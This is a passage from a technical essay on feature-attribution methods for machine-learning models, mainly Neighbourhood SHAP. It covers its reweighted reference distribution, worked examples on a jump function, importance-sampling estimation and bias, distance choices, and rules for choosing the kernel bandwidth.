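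Methods that use only nearby inputs can also fail to provide recourse, for a separate reason. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that no attribution method can both vary continuously with x and always point users towards a change that helps them. For example, let f(x) = x², and suppose a person needs an output of at least 1 and can change x by at most 1. Someone at 0.1 has to increase x, so the score should be positive, while someone at −0.1 has to decrease x, so the score should be negative. A continuous score must therefore be zero at some point between them, where it gives no direction even though recourse is available. The result applies to gradients, LIME and SHAP, which is a reason not to blame every failure at recourse on the population reference.

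*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limitation. When features are collinear, equally good models can rank them in different orders, so no single stable ranking can be faithful to all of those models. Bilodeau and colleagues' result holds even for a single model with independent features.

### A height rather than a slope

Enouen and Liu offer the most direct defence of SHAP. They argue that its scores are heights, so tests about slopes are ill-posed. In an additive model, the Shapley value of feature j is gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ, which is the height of the curve gⱼ at xⱼ relative to its average. On this argument, SHAP is not at fault for failing to show whether the curve rises or falls there.

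Enouen and Liu add that SHAP can answer the questions in the impossibility theorem if the user computes more than one explanation. The user varies feature j, holds the other features fixed, and recalculates the scores at each value. For the jump function with x₂ = 2, feature 1's score switches from −3.75 to 3.75 at x₁ = 0. The user can then see that x₁ = 0.05 is close to the switch and x₁ = 2 is not. They acknowledge that this is compatible with the theorem, which is about the scores at a single point.

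They also point out that the trace fails when features interact, and prove that SHAP can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if the class has no interactions. In the earlier example, f(x) = x₁ − 2x₁x₂ with x₂ = 1, feature 1 scores 0 at every value of x₁, so its trace is flat even though the output falls steadily as x₁ increases. The fall shows up in feature 2's score instead, which changes with x₁. By completeness, adding up all the scores at each point of the trace recovers f exactly, apart from a constant. But the user could learn the same thing without SHAP by querying the model at each point.

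To check whether interactions are a problem, Enouen and Liu suggest training a generalised additive model, a sum of one-feature curves, on the same task. If it performs as well as the black box, SHAP is broadly trustworthy there. In their experiments, it often performed worse. On forest cover data, a neural network reached 80.4% accuracy and the additive model 72.4%. On photographs of 200 bird species, the figures were 65.0% and 33.2%. For hourly bike-sharing demand, the additive model's normalised squared error was 17.4%, against 6.59% for the network, largely because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day.

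Equal accuracy is limited evidence that a black box uses no interactions, since it can use them even on a task that does not need them. Enouen and Liu's alternative check, which tests whether an additive model can reproduce the black box's own predictions, is better for explaining f.

The defence is right that a population contrast is often what a user needs and that a purely local method can miss it. At x₁ = 100 in the jump function, no realistic change to feature 1 would alter the output, so any method confined to the neighbourhood would score the feature zero. Yet the positive sign of x₁ is a large part of why this output is 8 when the average is 0.5. An auditor who wants to know what sets one applicant apart from the rest needs that information.

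But anyone who defends the scores as heights must also accept that it is a mistake to read them as advice on what to change, or as a sign that small changes are harmless, however accurately the software computes them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* also observes that Shapley frameworks make no explicit attempt to guide people's actions. The case for heights also doesn't require measuring them from the average of the entire population.

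## Neighbourhood SHAP: comparing an input with its neighbours

Neighbourhood SHAP, a method by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, compares a model's output for an input with its average output for similar inputs. It changes only the reference distribution in the Shapley calculation. When comparing a loan applicant with others, for example, it gives most of the weight to applicants of about the same age, income and debt, rather than choosing applicants at random.

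The two comparisons can disagree about whether a prediction is high or low. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues draw a one-feature model whose output has a local minimum at x but falls lower still in the tails of the data. The output at x is above the population average but below the neighbourhood average, so ordinary SHAP gives a positive score and Neighbourhood SHAP gives a negative one.

### Reweighting the reference distribution

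Let X* be a randomly drawn individual who supplies the replacement values for the features outside the coalition S. The method starts from an ordinary reference distribution r, which can be marginal or conditional. The user then picks a distance D and a bandwidth σ. Together these define a kernel, a function that turns distance into weight:

d(x*) = exp(−D(x, x*)² / σ²)

At σ = 0.5, an individual at distance 0.5 from x has 37% of the weight of someone identical to x, and an individual at distance 1 has 2%. Multiplying the kernel by the reference distribution gives the neighbourhood distribution

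n(x*) = c × d(x*) × r(x*)

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The value function is the model's expected output when the features in S keep their values in x and the others come from this distribution:

v(S) = Eₙ[ f(x_S, X*_rest) ]

The last step is to put v into the usual Shapley formula.

The kernel alone would give equal weight to all points at the same distance from x, including combinations of age and income that nobody has. Multiplying it by r makes neighbours at the same distance count in proportion to how common they are.

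### Which properties survive

All four Shapley axioms still hold, as Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note in their supplement, because Neighbourhood SHAP only swaps one v for another.

Completeness takes a new form, though. With every feature kept, v is still f(x), but with no feature kept it is now the average output over the neighbourhood. The scores therefore sum to

φ₁ + … + φₘ = f(x) − Eₙ[ f(X*) ]

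If an applicant and all their neighbours get about the same prediction, the applicant's neighbourhood scores will sum to nearly zero, even if that prediction is far from the population average. This makes it risky to compare the sizes of neighbourhood scores and ordinary ones. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest dividing each set of scores by its standard deviation or by the sum of its absolute values. That makes the relative sizes comparable, but the rescaled scores no longer add up to a difference in outputs.

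Neighbourhood SHAP does not satisfy demand monotonicity, which Sundararajan and Najmi list among the desirable features of an attribution. This property requires that if f never falls as feature j rises, then raising xⱼ never lowers the score of j. Marginal Shapley values satisfy it because raising xⱼ cannot lower the outputs in which j is kept and does not affect the others. In Neighbourhood SHAP, raising xⱼ also moves the neighbourhood, which changes the comparison group.

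Anyone who wants local scores has to give up demand monotonicity. The jump function, which equals 2x₂² for positive x₁ and −x₂² otherwise, never falls as x₁ rises. Yet Ghalebikesabi and colleagues want the score of feature 1 to shrink as x₁ moves away from the jump, and no method can do that and satisfy demand monotonicity.

### The jump function at σ = 0.5

Suppose again that both features are independent and standard normal, and that x = (x₁, 2). At σ = 0.5, as in the linear fit, each feature is normal in the neighbourhood, with a mean of 8/9 of its value in x and a standard deviation of 1/3. Two numbers summarise the neighbourhood. Let p be the probability that a neighbour's x₁ is positive, and let M be the neighbours' average x₂², which is 1.778² + 0.111 = 3.27. The value function is then:

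| Features kept | Expected output if x₁ > 0 | Expected output if x₁ ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3p − 1)M | (3p − 1)M |
| Feature 1 | 2M | −M |
| Feature 2 | 4(3p − 1) | 4(3p − 1) |
| Both | 8 | −4 |

The factor 3p − 1 appears because a share p of neighbours follow the formula 2x₂² and the other 1 − p follow −x₂². Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orderings gives, for positive x₁,

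φ₁ = 1.5(1 − p)(M + 4)

φ₂ = 0.5(3p + 1)(4 − M)

For the whole population, p = 0.5 and M = 1, and both formulas give the ordinary score of 3.75. For negative x₁, the same steps give φ₁ = −1.5p(M + 4) and φ₂ = −0.5(2 − 3p)(4 − M).

| x₁ | Output | Neighbourhood average | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | −3.23 | −0.04 | −0.72 |
| −0.1 | −4 | 0.60 | −4.31 | −0.30 |
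| 0.1 | 8 | 2.67 | 4.31 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5.65 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 8 | 6.51 | 0.04 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.54 | 0.00 | 1.46 |

Feature 1's attribution now reflects the model's behaviour near the input, as a local explanation should. At x₁ = 0.1, about 39% of the neighbours lie across the jump, so a positive x₁ distinguishes this input from many of them. At x₁ = 1, only 0.4% do, so a positive x₁ distinguishes the input from almost none of its neighbours.

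Near the jump, the score of 4.31 is higher than the population score of 3.75, although fewer than half of the neighbours are on the other side. The score is higher because the jump has a height of 3x₂², and x₂² averages 3.27 among the neighbours but only 1 in the population.

The score of feature 2 also changes, from 1.03 to 1.46, even though x₂ stays at 2. A high x₂² raises the output on the right of the jump and lowers it on the left, so neighbours from the left reduce the score.

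### What the neighbours leave out

At x₁ = 2, feature 1 has a neighbourhood score of zero, which no longer reflects how the feature's sign separates this input from the population. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest also reporting the population score minus the neighbourhood score, which they call Anti-Neighbourhood SHAP. By the linearity axiom, these differences are the Shapley values for the population expectation minus the neighbourhood expectation.

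The anti-neighbourhood scores sum to the neighbourhood average minus the population average. At x₁ = 1, they are 3.71 for feature 1 and 2.30 for feature 2, which sum to 6.51 − 0.5 = 6.01. A user can therefore split the full difference of 7.5 between the prediction at x and the population average into two parts. The neighbourhood average is 6.01 above the population average, and the prediction at x is 1.49 above the neighbourhood average.

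This is a useful addition, but the name invites a mistake. One might take an anti-neighbourhood score for a comparison of x with distant individuals. In the estimate, each individual's weight is proportional to

1 − (kernel weight) / (average kernel weight)

This weight is close to 1 far from x but negative near x, and the weights sum to zero. At x₁ = 0.1, the anti-neighbourhood score of feature 1 is 3.75 − 4.31 = −0.56. Comparing x directly with distant individuals, weighting each of them by 1 − d, gives feature 1 a score of about 3.74. The negative score therefore means only that feature 1 matters more among the neighbours than in the population, not that it lowers the output relative to distant inputs.

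### Estimating the scores

Nobody needs to know the neighbourhood distribution in order to average over it. One draws L individuals from the ordinary reference distribution, queries the model on the same hybrid inputs that Kernel SHAP uses, and takes a weighted average:

v(S) ≈ Σ dᵢ f(x_S, x*ᵢ) / Σ dᵢ

Here f(x_S, x*ᵢ) is the model's output when the features in S come from x and the rest come from individual i, and dᵢ is that individual's kernel weight. Kernel SHAP is the special case in which all the weights are equal. The neighbourhood version still queries the model on inputs far from x, but gives their outputs almost no weight.

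Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling. Importance sampling uses draws from one distribution to estimate an average under another, giving more weight to draws that are more likely under the second distribution than under the first. The self-normalised version divides by the total weight, so the constant c cancels and nobody has to calculate it.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues wrongly call this estimator unbiased in their June 2021 preprint. In the published version they correctly call it "consistent", since the estimate approaches the true value as L grows, but for any finite L its expected value can differ from the true value. With a single reference individual, the weight cancels out of the fraction, so the estimate of the neighbourhood average is just the output for a random member of the population. Its expected value is then the population average, however small σ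 is. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) traces the bias to the estimator's form, a quotient of two estimates from the same draws.

Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, show that if the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the bias is at most 12κ/L and the mean squared error at most 4κ/L. Here κ is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight, so it equals 1 if all weights are the same and grows as they become more uneven. The paper also presents a method that reduces the bias by repeatedly resampling from the same draws, with little extra computation.

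For Neighbourhood SHAP, the bias is negligible compared with random error. For the jump function at x = (0.1, 2) with σ = 0.5, κ is about 25, so 2,000 reference individuals give about as much information as 78 equally weighted ones. Under a standard large-sample approximation, the estimated neighbourhood average has a bias of −0.01 and a standard error of 0.6, so adding reference individuals would help far more than correcting the bias.

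Even without kernel weights, the random error can be large. Merrick and Taly explained a model of hourly bike rentals with 100 references and got a score of −10 for the hour of the day, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues derive a formula for the variance of neighbourhood scores, but it adds up the variances for each coalition as if the errors were independent. The errors are correlated because the same reference individuals supply the replacement values for every coalition, so the resulting intervals may be too wide or too narrow.

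### A kernel regression whose error is the explanation

Nadaraya and Watson separately proposed the estimator's formula in 1964 as a way to fit a curve through data without assuming the curve's shape. To estimate the average of Y at a point z, their method averages all the observed values of Y, giving more weight to observations close to z. Here Y is the model's output on a hybrid input, and z consists of x's values for the removed features.

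The Nadaraya-Watson estimator is usually justified by taking the formula for the conditional expectation of Y at z and replacing the unknown probability densities with kernel estimates, which gives a weighted average. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues justify the same average as importance sampling, where data drawn from one distribution are used to estimate an expectation under another, here the neighbourhood distribution around z. The proof consists of writing out both formulas and checking that they match.

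The two justifications have different targets. In a kernel regression, the target is the expected output when the removed features have exactly their values in x. The remaining features also have their values in x, so the target for every coalition is f(x), which takes one query to find. At a fixed bandwidth, the regression misses this target because it averages over points near x. In the importance-sampling account, that average is the target.

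Neighbourhood SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and a kernel regression's estimate among the features. This difference counts as error in a kernel regression. In the jump function at x = (0.1, 2), the regression on both features gives 2.67 where the true output is 8, and the scores of 4.31 and 1.03 account for the difference of 5.33. Someone using a kernel regression would choose a narrow bandwidth to make this difference small. In Neighbourhood SHAP that would make every score vanish, so advice on bandwidths from the regression literature does not transfer directly.

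### Why a new bandwidth costs almost nothing

The hybrid inputs do not depend on the bandwidth σ, so once the user has the model's outputs for all of them, changing σ requires only new weights and a new weighted average. This avoids considerable computation, because querying the model usually takes the most.

The default set-up of the timing tests by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues has 11 features, which give 2,048 coalitions, and 100 reference individuals, making about 205,000 hybrid inputs. Neighbourhood SHAP can use the model's outputs on these inputs to produce scores for 50 or 500 bandwidths. A method that draws new points around x for each bandwidth, for instance by adding Gaussian noise, would need about 10 million queries for 50 bandwidths.

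For C coalitions, each bandwidth adds simple arithmetic of order C times L or C times m, whichever is larger. The first bandwidth needs as many queries as Kernel SHAP, so Neighbourhood SHAP does not reduce the initial work of computing Shapley values.

When the same draws are reused, most of them are far from x and contribute little, as the figure of 78 out of 2,000 shows. Drawing new points near x would make better use of each query, but some of those points might describe people who could not exist. Reuse is clearly the better choice when a user wants scores at many bandwidths, since the saving grows with each one.

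### Distance over which features?

The published formulas are inconsistent about which features count towards the distance. In the main text, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues weight an individual by distance from x in the removed features only, but one formula in their supplement uses the distance in all features, including those that the coalition keeps.

The two versions agree if the features are independent under the reference distribution and the kernel is a product of one factor per feature, as the exponential kernel with Euclidean distance is. The factors for the kept features then cancel when we normalise, so they don't affect the distribution of the other features. Both conditions hold for the jump function, so its scores are the same in both versions.

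When features are dependent, the versions can differ, which affects one of the main attractions of marginal Shapley values. In the earlier example of the men-only hiring model, the applicant pool is 10% women who lift poorly, 40% men who lift poorly and 50% men who lift well. Suppose the instance is a man who lifts well, and the kernel halves an individual's weight for each feature that differs from his.

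| Features kept | v, distance over removed features | v, distance over all features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| Sex | 1 | 1 |
| Lifting | 0.947 | 0.966 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When the distance covers all features, lifting scores 0 and sex scores 0.034. When it covers only the removed features, lifting scores −0.009 and sex scores 0.044. Lifting's score is then a fifth the size of the score for sex, even though the model does not use lifting.

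This happens because the distance no longer includes lifting once lifting is kept. Poor lifters, whose weight was halved because of their lifting, return to full weight. All the women in the pool are poor lifters, so women become a larger part of the comparison group and the expected output falls. As with the conditional reference, a feature that f ignores gets a non-zero score without violating the dummy axiom.

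Merrick and Taly prove that a feature the model doesn't use always scores zero if the reference distribution is the same for every coalition. The all-features version meets this condition, but the other version may not. The all-features version is also an instance of what Sundararajan and Najmi call Random Baseline Shapley, in which all the replacement values come from one random individual, whichever features are absent.

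A fixed reference distribution has a further advantage, which Merrick and Taly also prove. Let φⱼ(x, x*) be the score of feature j when a single individual x* is the only reference. The score under a whole distribution is then the average of these single-reference scores, so for Neighbourhood SHAP

φⱼ ≈ Σ dᵢ φⱼ(x, x*ᵢ) / Σ dᵢ

An applicant's explanation is thus a weighted average of comparisons with one neighbour at a time. The supplement by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues contains a similar formula whose weights depend on the coalition. That cannot be correct as written, because each single-reference score is already an average over coalitions. The formula holds only if the weights are the same for every coalition.

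The decomposition also lets us check whether the average is representative. In Merrick and Taly's bike example, which used the full test set, the average score for the hour was close to zero because positive and negative scores cancelled, even though the hour had the largest score of any feature in over 60% of the single comparisons. The same can happen among neighbours if half of them are from a busier hour than the input and half from a quieter one.

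Weighting by all features makes the weights more uneven. For the jump function at x = (0.1, 2) and the coalition that keeps feature 2, 2,000 references are worth only about 78 equally weighted ones, compared with about 910 when the weights use distance in feature 1 alone. That loss seems acceptable in return for a guarantee that unused features score zero, particularly if the user wants to show that a model ignores sex or race. Anyone who chooses the other version should at least say so, because the two versions estimate different quantities and more data will not make them agree.

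### The case against fitting a surrogate

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues present Neighbourhood SHAP as an alternative to fitting a line near x. They repeat Rudin's dilemma, and they claim that their method assumes no particular shape for f and that each score is an expected change in f itself.

The second claim follows from the definition. Every term in the score of feature j is the difference between two outputs of f, one with j set to its value in x and one with j taken from a neighbour. Computing these differences involves no fitting, so a poor fit cannot distort them.

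The instance (−0.1, 2), just left of the jump, shows the benefit. A line fitted at σ = 0.5 has a slope of 0.66 in feature 2, although the output falls as x₂ rises. With the same neighbours, Neighbourhood SHAP gives feature 2 a score of −0.30, the average of its contributions when it comes first and when it comes second. When feature 2 comes first, its contribution is 0.13, which is positive because, like the slope, it mixes neighbours from both sides of the jump. The second contribution, which has no counterpart in a fitted line, is −0.73 because x₁ is already fixed at −0.1 and every comparison is on the left of the jump.

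Kernel SHAP is itself a regression, so the claim to do without a surrogate needs some qualification. As Aas and colleagues write it out, Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to the values v(S), with indicators of which features are present as inputs. The model is linear in these indicators, not in the feature values, and f can have any shape.

This additive model usually fits imperfectly. For the jump function at (0.1, 2), it starts from 2.67 and adds 4.31 when feature 1 is kept, which gives 6.97, but the true v is 6.54. The error is much larger with the population as the reference, where the model gives 4.25 and the true v is 2. The model is more accurate with neighbours in this example because the two features interact less within the neighbourhood than across the population. But a user who sees only the scores cannot tell how large the remaining interaction is.

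The slopes of a line fitted to Gaussian neighbours also describe f itself, so the choice between the two methods depends on what the user wants to know. Where f is smooth, the slope gives many users information they want and cannot get from a neighbourhood score. The case for Neighbourhood SHAP is strongest where f jumps or bends sharply within the neighbourhood, because an average slope is then of little use.

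### How far it meets the four requirements

A theory of local explanation needs a target, a neighbourhood, a guarantee and an interpretation. Neighbourhood SHAP's target is exactly defined once the user has chosen the reference distribution, the distance, the bandwidth and the features that the distance covers. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* points out that summarising the background data by clusters, a common shortcut, changes this target, whereas sampling rows at random does not. SHAP and Neighbourhood SHAP have different targets, so a disagreement between them does not mean that either is wrong.

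Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of choices that studies should report along with their attributions. Under this checklist, a study that uses Neighbourhood SHAP would have to report all four settings.

The neighbourhood is explicit, unlike in tabular LIME, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one distance to another. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues standardise the numerical features in their experiments and use Euclidean distance, counting two different categories as one unit apart. A change of one standard deviation in income is then as large as the difference between married and divorced. Nobody has shown that this matches what a user would mean by a similar person. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean distance can mislead when there are many features, and recommend using distances learned by random forests then.

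The method has its guarantee: with all coalitions included, the estimated scores approach the target as the number of reference individuals grows.

The main remaining difficulty is interpreting the scores. A neighbourhood score measures how much feature j distinguishes x from similar inputs, in terms of the model's output. This is clear, but it does not always answer the user's question, which may call for a different comparison. To explain why a student's essay got a B+, for example, Merrick and Taly would compare it with essays that got an A−.

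In one of their tests, a model gave a rejected loan applicant a default score of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to that score. When the comparison was with accepted applicants only, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. If most of an applicant's neighbours were also rejected, comparing the applicant with them may hide the contributions of such features even more than comparing the applicant with everybody.

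Merrick and Taly also explained a surprisingly low income prediction for a well-educated person. They found that 55% of the reference individuals resembled that person and also had low predictions. Comparing the person with these individuals gave every feature a score close to zero. Merrick and Taly call them irrelevant references, which is correct if the goal is to explain why the prediction is low, but they are the only relevant references for explaining what sets this person apart from similar people.

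Neighbourhood scores, like ordinary Shapley values, are differences in the model's output, not slopes. For a linear model with independent features, Aas and colleagues show that a feature's ordinary score is its weight times the difference between its value in x and its population mean. Neighbourhood SHAP replaces the population mean with the neighbourhood mean. If the features are standard normal and σ = 0.5, the neighbourhood mean is 8/9 of the value in x, so every score is one-ninth of the ordinary one. The features keep the same ranking, and the smaller scores give the user no new information about the model.

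The sign of a score can also mislead. At (2, −2), the jump function has a slope of −8 in feature 2, but the feature's score is positive. Comparing x with its neighbours reduces the score from 3.75 to 1.46 but doesn't make it negative.

Neighbourhood SHAP offers some protection against the construction behind the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. In the example at x = 0, SHAP gave a score of 1 to two models that return t and −t between −1 and 1, provided that both returned −3.15 outside that interval. With neighbourhood weights at σ = 0.5, only 0.27% of the reference distribution lies outside the interval, so getting the same score requires an output of about −370. A model that returns probabilities could not produce such an output, because its outputs must stay between 0 and 1.

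Yet without any tampering, the rising model and the falling model both get a neighbourhood score of exactly zero, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The neighbours lie evenly on both sides of x, and their outputs average to the output at x.

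## What the width of the neighbourhood changes

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly an individual's weight, exp(−distance²/σ²), falls with distance from x. A very large σ gives everyone about the same weight, which results in ordinary SHAP. A very small σ puts almost all the weight on individuals nearly identical to x. If f is continuous at x, their outputs are almost the same as that of x, so all the scores go to zero.

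Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate both limits with f(x) = x and a standard normal reference distribution. Each score is then σ²/(2 + σ²) times the ordinary score, or 99.5% of it for σ = 20, 33% for σ = 1 and 0.5% for σ = 0.1.

The limit of zero requires continuity. If x lies on the edge of the jump function, at (0, 2), half the neighbours stay on the other side however small σ becomes, and the score of feature 1 tends to −6.

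### Just before the scores vanish

Suppose that f is smooth, the features are independent, and the reference distribution has a smooth density r that is positive at x. Write a neighbour as x + u. The kernel alone would give each uⱼ a mean of zero and a variance of σ²/2. Multiplying by r shifts the neighbours towards the side where data are denser, so for small σ

average of uⱼ ≈ (σ²/2) ∂ⱼ log r

average of uⱼ² ≈ σ²/2

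where ∂ⱼ means the slope in feature j at x. Products of two different features average to something of order σ⁴, which we can ignore. Now expand f to second order around x and average over the neighbours. Taking feature j from the neighbours instead of from x changes the expected output by

(σ²/2) [ ∂ⱼf · ∂ⱼ log r + ½ ∂ⱼⱼf ]

where ∂ⱼⱼf is the curvature, or second derivative, of f in feature j. Keeping feature j at its value in x reverses this change, whichever other features are in the coalition. The score is therefore

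φⱼ ≈ −(σ²/2) [ ∂ⱼf · ∂ⱼ log r + ½ ∂ⱼⱼf ]

This formula is derived from the definition of Neighbourhood SHAP and is not a published theorem. As a check, for f(x) = x² at x = 1 with a standard normal reference and σ = 0.1, the slope of f is 2, the slope of log r is −1 and the curvature of f is 2. The formula then gives 0.005, and the exact score is 0.00495. At σ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.125 and the exact score is 0.099, so the formula is a useful guide only when the neighbourhood is narrow.

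With one feature, the formula is the bias of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator with the sign reversed. Murray Rosenblatt derived this bias for small bandwidths in 1969, and *An Upper Bound of the Bias of Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Regression* (2020) restates the theorem and notes that it becomes less accurate as the bandwidth grows. The part of the bias that involves the density is called "design bias" because it comes from how the data are distributed, as the textbook section *Asymptotic properties* explains. Statisticians regard design bias as a nuisance, but in Neighbourhood SHAP it is part of the explanation, and for a linear model it is the whole explanation.

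### How x stands out, not how f responds

A linear model has no curvature, so its narrow-width score is the slope of f times the slope of log r, up to a constant. Where the density is flat, the score is zero whatever the slope of f.

Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and f has a slope of 3 with respect to it. At x = 1, the neighbours lie equally on both sides and their outputs average to f(x), so the feature scores zero, as it would if the slope were 300. At x = 10, on the edge of the data, all the neighbours have lower values, and the score at σ = 0.5 is 0.85. A line fitted near x would have a slope of 3 in both places.

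An auditor who takes a zero score to mean that the model does not use income could be badly wrong. The score can be zero because the applicant's income is in the middle of an evenly spread group of neighbours, even if small changes in income strongly affect the model's output.

With the jump function, the sign can also depend on the data. At (−1, 2) and σ = 0.5, feature 2 scores −0.72, which has the same sign as the slope, but this depends on the reference distribution being bell-shaped. Most neighbours have an x₂ below 2 because normal data are denser there, and on this side of the jump a lower x₂ means a higher output.

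With a flat reference, the neighbours spread evenly around x₂ = 2. The function −x₂² bends downwards, so their average output is slightly below −4, and feature 2 scores +0.12, although the model, the instance and the slope of −4 are unchanged. With the bell-shaped reference, the narrow-width score can also be positive where the output falls as x₂ rises. This happens at (−1, 0.5), because the curvature outweighs the effect of the density.

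A narrow enough neighbourhood guarantees the right sign for a fitted line, but not for the Neighbourhood SHAP score. This weakens the case for preferring the scores to a fitted line on the grounds that they have the right sign, though it does not make them wrong as comparisons.

The derivation implies that, in a narrow neighbourhood, a feature contributes almost the same amount to every coalition, so averaging over all the orderings barely changes the result. For a smooth f, one could replace each feature in turn with its values at neighbouring points, which takes m averages instead of 2^m.

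### How many neighbours are left

A narrow neighbourhood also leaves few individuals to average over. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted individuals that would be worth as much as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For an instance at the centre of a standard normal distribution, each feature multiplies the effective share of the references by

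√(1 + 4/σ²) / (1 + 2/σ²)

At σ = 0.5 this share is 46% with one feature, 21% with two and 0.04% with ten. With ten features, 2,000 references would therefore count as 0.8 of an individual. No actual sample can count as less than one, so a figure this low means that a single individual typically holds most of the weight.

An instance further out has even fewer neighbours. At two standard deviations from the centre, the share for one feature falls from 46% to 9%. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found in simulations that scores at small bandwidths became unstable in the sparse tails of the data. For a model of bike rentals, they report a standard error of about 582 for the hour-of-day score at the narrow end of their bandwidth range and 131 at the wide end, compared with 128 for ordinary SHAP.

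With a fixed set of references, the estimated scores do not go to zero as σ shrinks. The estimator divides by the total weight, so the nearest individual ends up with all of it, and the estimate becomes a comparison between x and that individual. Sizeable scores at a tiny bandwidth may therefore reflect only how x differs from one person.

Noise becomes a problem well before that point. In the example of f(x) = x² at x = 1 with σ = 0.1, 2,000 references give an effective sample size of about 121. The standard error is 0.009, which is larger than the true score of 0.005. Even with only one feature, it would take about 27,000 references to bring the standard error down to half the score.

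The number of references needed rises steeply as σ shrinks. Where f has a slope, the score shrinks like σ², while the differences between the neighbours' outputs shrink only like σ and the effective sample size shrinks like σ^m. Halving σ therefore requires 2^(m+2) times as many references to keep the same relative precision, which is 16 times as many for two features and 4,096 times as many for ten.

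### Which distance?

Every feature included in the distance reduces the effective share of references, even if f ignores that feature. If the features are independent, leaving an ignored feature out of the distance changes none of the scores. For a model that uses only two of its ten features, leaving out the other eight could raise the effective share from 0.04% to 21%. This is a good argument for the distances learned by random forests that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend for data with many features. Trees split mostly on features that help with prediction, so the others barely affect which references count as neighbours. If the features are dependent, though, leaving out an ignored feature changes the comparison group and usually the scores.

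Widening the bandwidth σ as features are added does not make Euclidean distance work. Squared distances between random individuals grow in proportion to the number of features, but their relative spread shrinks. With a fixed σ, one individual gets nearly all the weight, but if σ² grows at the same rate as the squared distances, everybody gets nearly equal weight and the method reduces to ordinary SHAP.

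*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) uses a quite different distance, weighted cosine similarity to the anomaly, to choose the background cases that SHAP compares it with. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size, so two buildings count as identical even if one uses twice as much energy as the other in every hour. This suits questions about the shape of daily consumption but not about its level.

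Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Local Spatial TreeSHAP*, measure distance geographically. They studied how well 779 communities in Beijing coped with the extreme rainstorm of July 2023, and argue for comparing a mountain community with others in the mountains rather than with the city centre. Two communities with identical features can therefore get different scores if their surroundings differ. This comparison is sensible for a planner, but neighbours on a map may have very different features, so scores that are local to a place need not describe how f behaves for inputs similar to x.

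### Rules for choosing σ

Kernel smoothing has a similar trade-off. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) explains that a narrow kernel reduces bias but averages over fewer effective samples. The standard choice is the width with the lowest total error. In density estimation with d features and n cases, this width shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+4)), according to Meilă's lecture notes, *Kernel and k-NN density estimation* (2023). With ten features, halving this width requires about 16,000 times as much data.

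Such a rule does not suit Neighbourhood SHAP, because it would drive the scores to zero as data accumulate.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest setting σ separately for each instance, for example so that the closest 25% of the observations hold no more than 75% of the weight. The table below shows the results of this rule for an instance at the centre of independent standard normal features. The last column applies to a linear model.

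| Features | Effective share at σ = 0.5 | Smallest σ under the rule | Effective share at that σ | Score relative to ordinary SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.41 | 38% | 8% |
| 2 | 21% | 0.72 | 37% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 1.52 | 30% | 54% |

The rule protects the sample size, since about a third of the references remain effective in every row, but it makes the explanation less local. With ten features, the neighbours vary almost three-quarters as much in each feature as the whole population does, and the scores are more than half the size of the ordinary ones. Anyone who reports these scores as "local" should say how wide the neighbourhood is.

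For images of handwritten digits, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues instead chose σ by trying several values on a validation set. They kept the value whose scores best identified which pixels to erase to move the model's prediction from 8 towards 3. This gives a definite answer, but it tunes σ to one test, and a user with a different question would have no reason to want the same width.

Most work on selecting the width automatically concerns LIME. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) found that widening LIME's kernel makes repeated explanations agree more but makes the linear surrogate fit worse. The user sets a minimum fit, such as an R² of 0.9, and their method searches for the largest width that achieves it. On a model of mortality risk, it selected a slightly larger width for one patient than for another. *Which LIME should I trust?* lists several alternatives, including one that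 adapts the kernel while training the surrogate and another, ExplainExplore, that lets the user adjust the kernel by hand.

OptiLIME's method of setting a requirement and taking the best width that meets it can also be used with Neighbourhood SHAP. The requirement must be different, though, because Neighbourhood SHAP fits no line to the feature values and so has no R² to set a target for. A user could instead require at least 200 effective references, for example, and take the smallest σ that provides them. With 2,000 references and ten standard normal features, that σ would be about 1.14 at the centre of the data.

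Zhao and colleagues take the width from the model, so they don't have to choose it separately. They fit a different random forest for each community, giving nearby communities more weight, and pick the neighbourhood size that predicts best for communities left out of the fitting. The same weights then define the comparison group for the Shapley values, so the model and its explanation use the same neighbourhood. This approach only works for models with such weights built in, and the width that predicts best may not be the one a planner would choose for a comparison.

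*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) finds no widely accepted criterion for choosing LIME's kernel width when the true structure of the data is unknown, and *Green LIME* also describes a reasonable width as still under discussion. Making the kernel narrow does not solve the problem. Gaudel et al. (2022) report in *s-LIME* that tabular LIME gives coefficients of zero on a wine dataset at σ = 0.1, which they call a paradox. The likely cause is the regression's penalty, which Visani and colleagues found to be most harmful at small widths. If so, removing the penalty would fix LIME's zeros, whereas those of Neighbourhood SHAP follow from its definition.

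### Plotting the scores against the width

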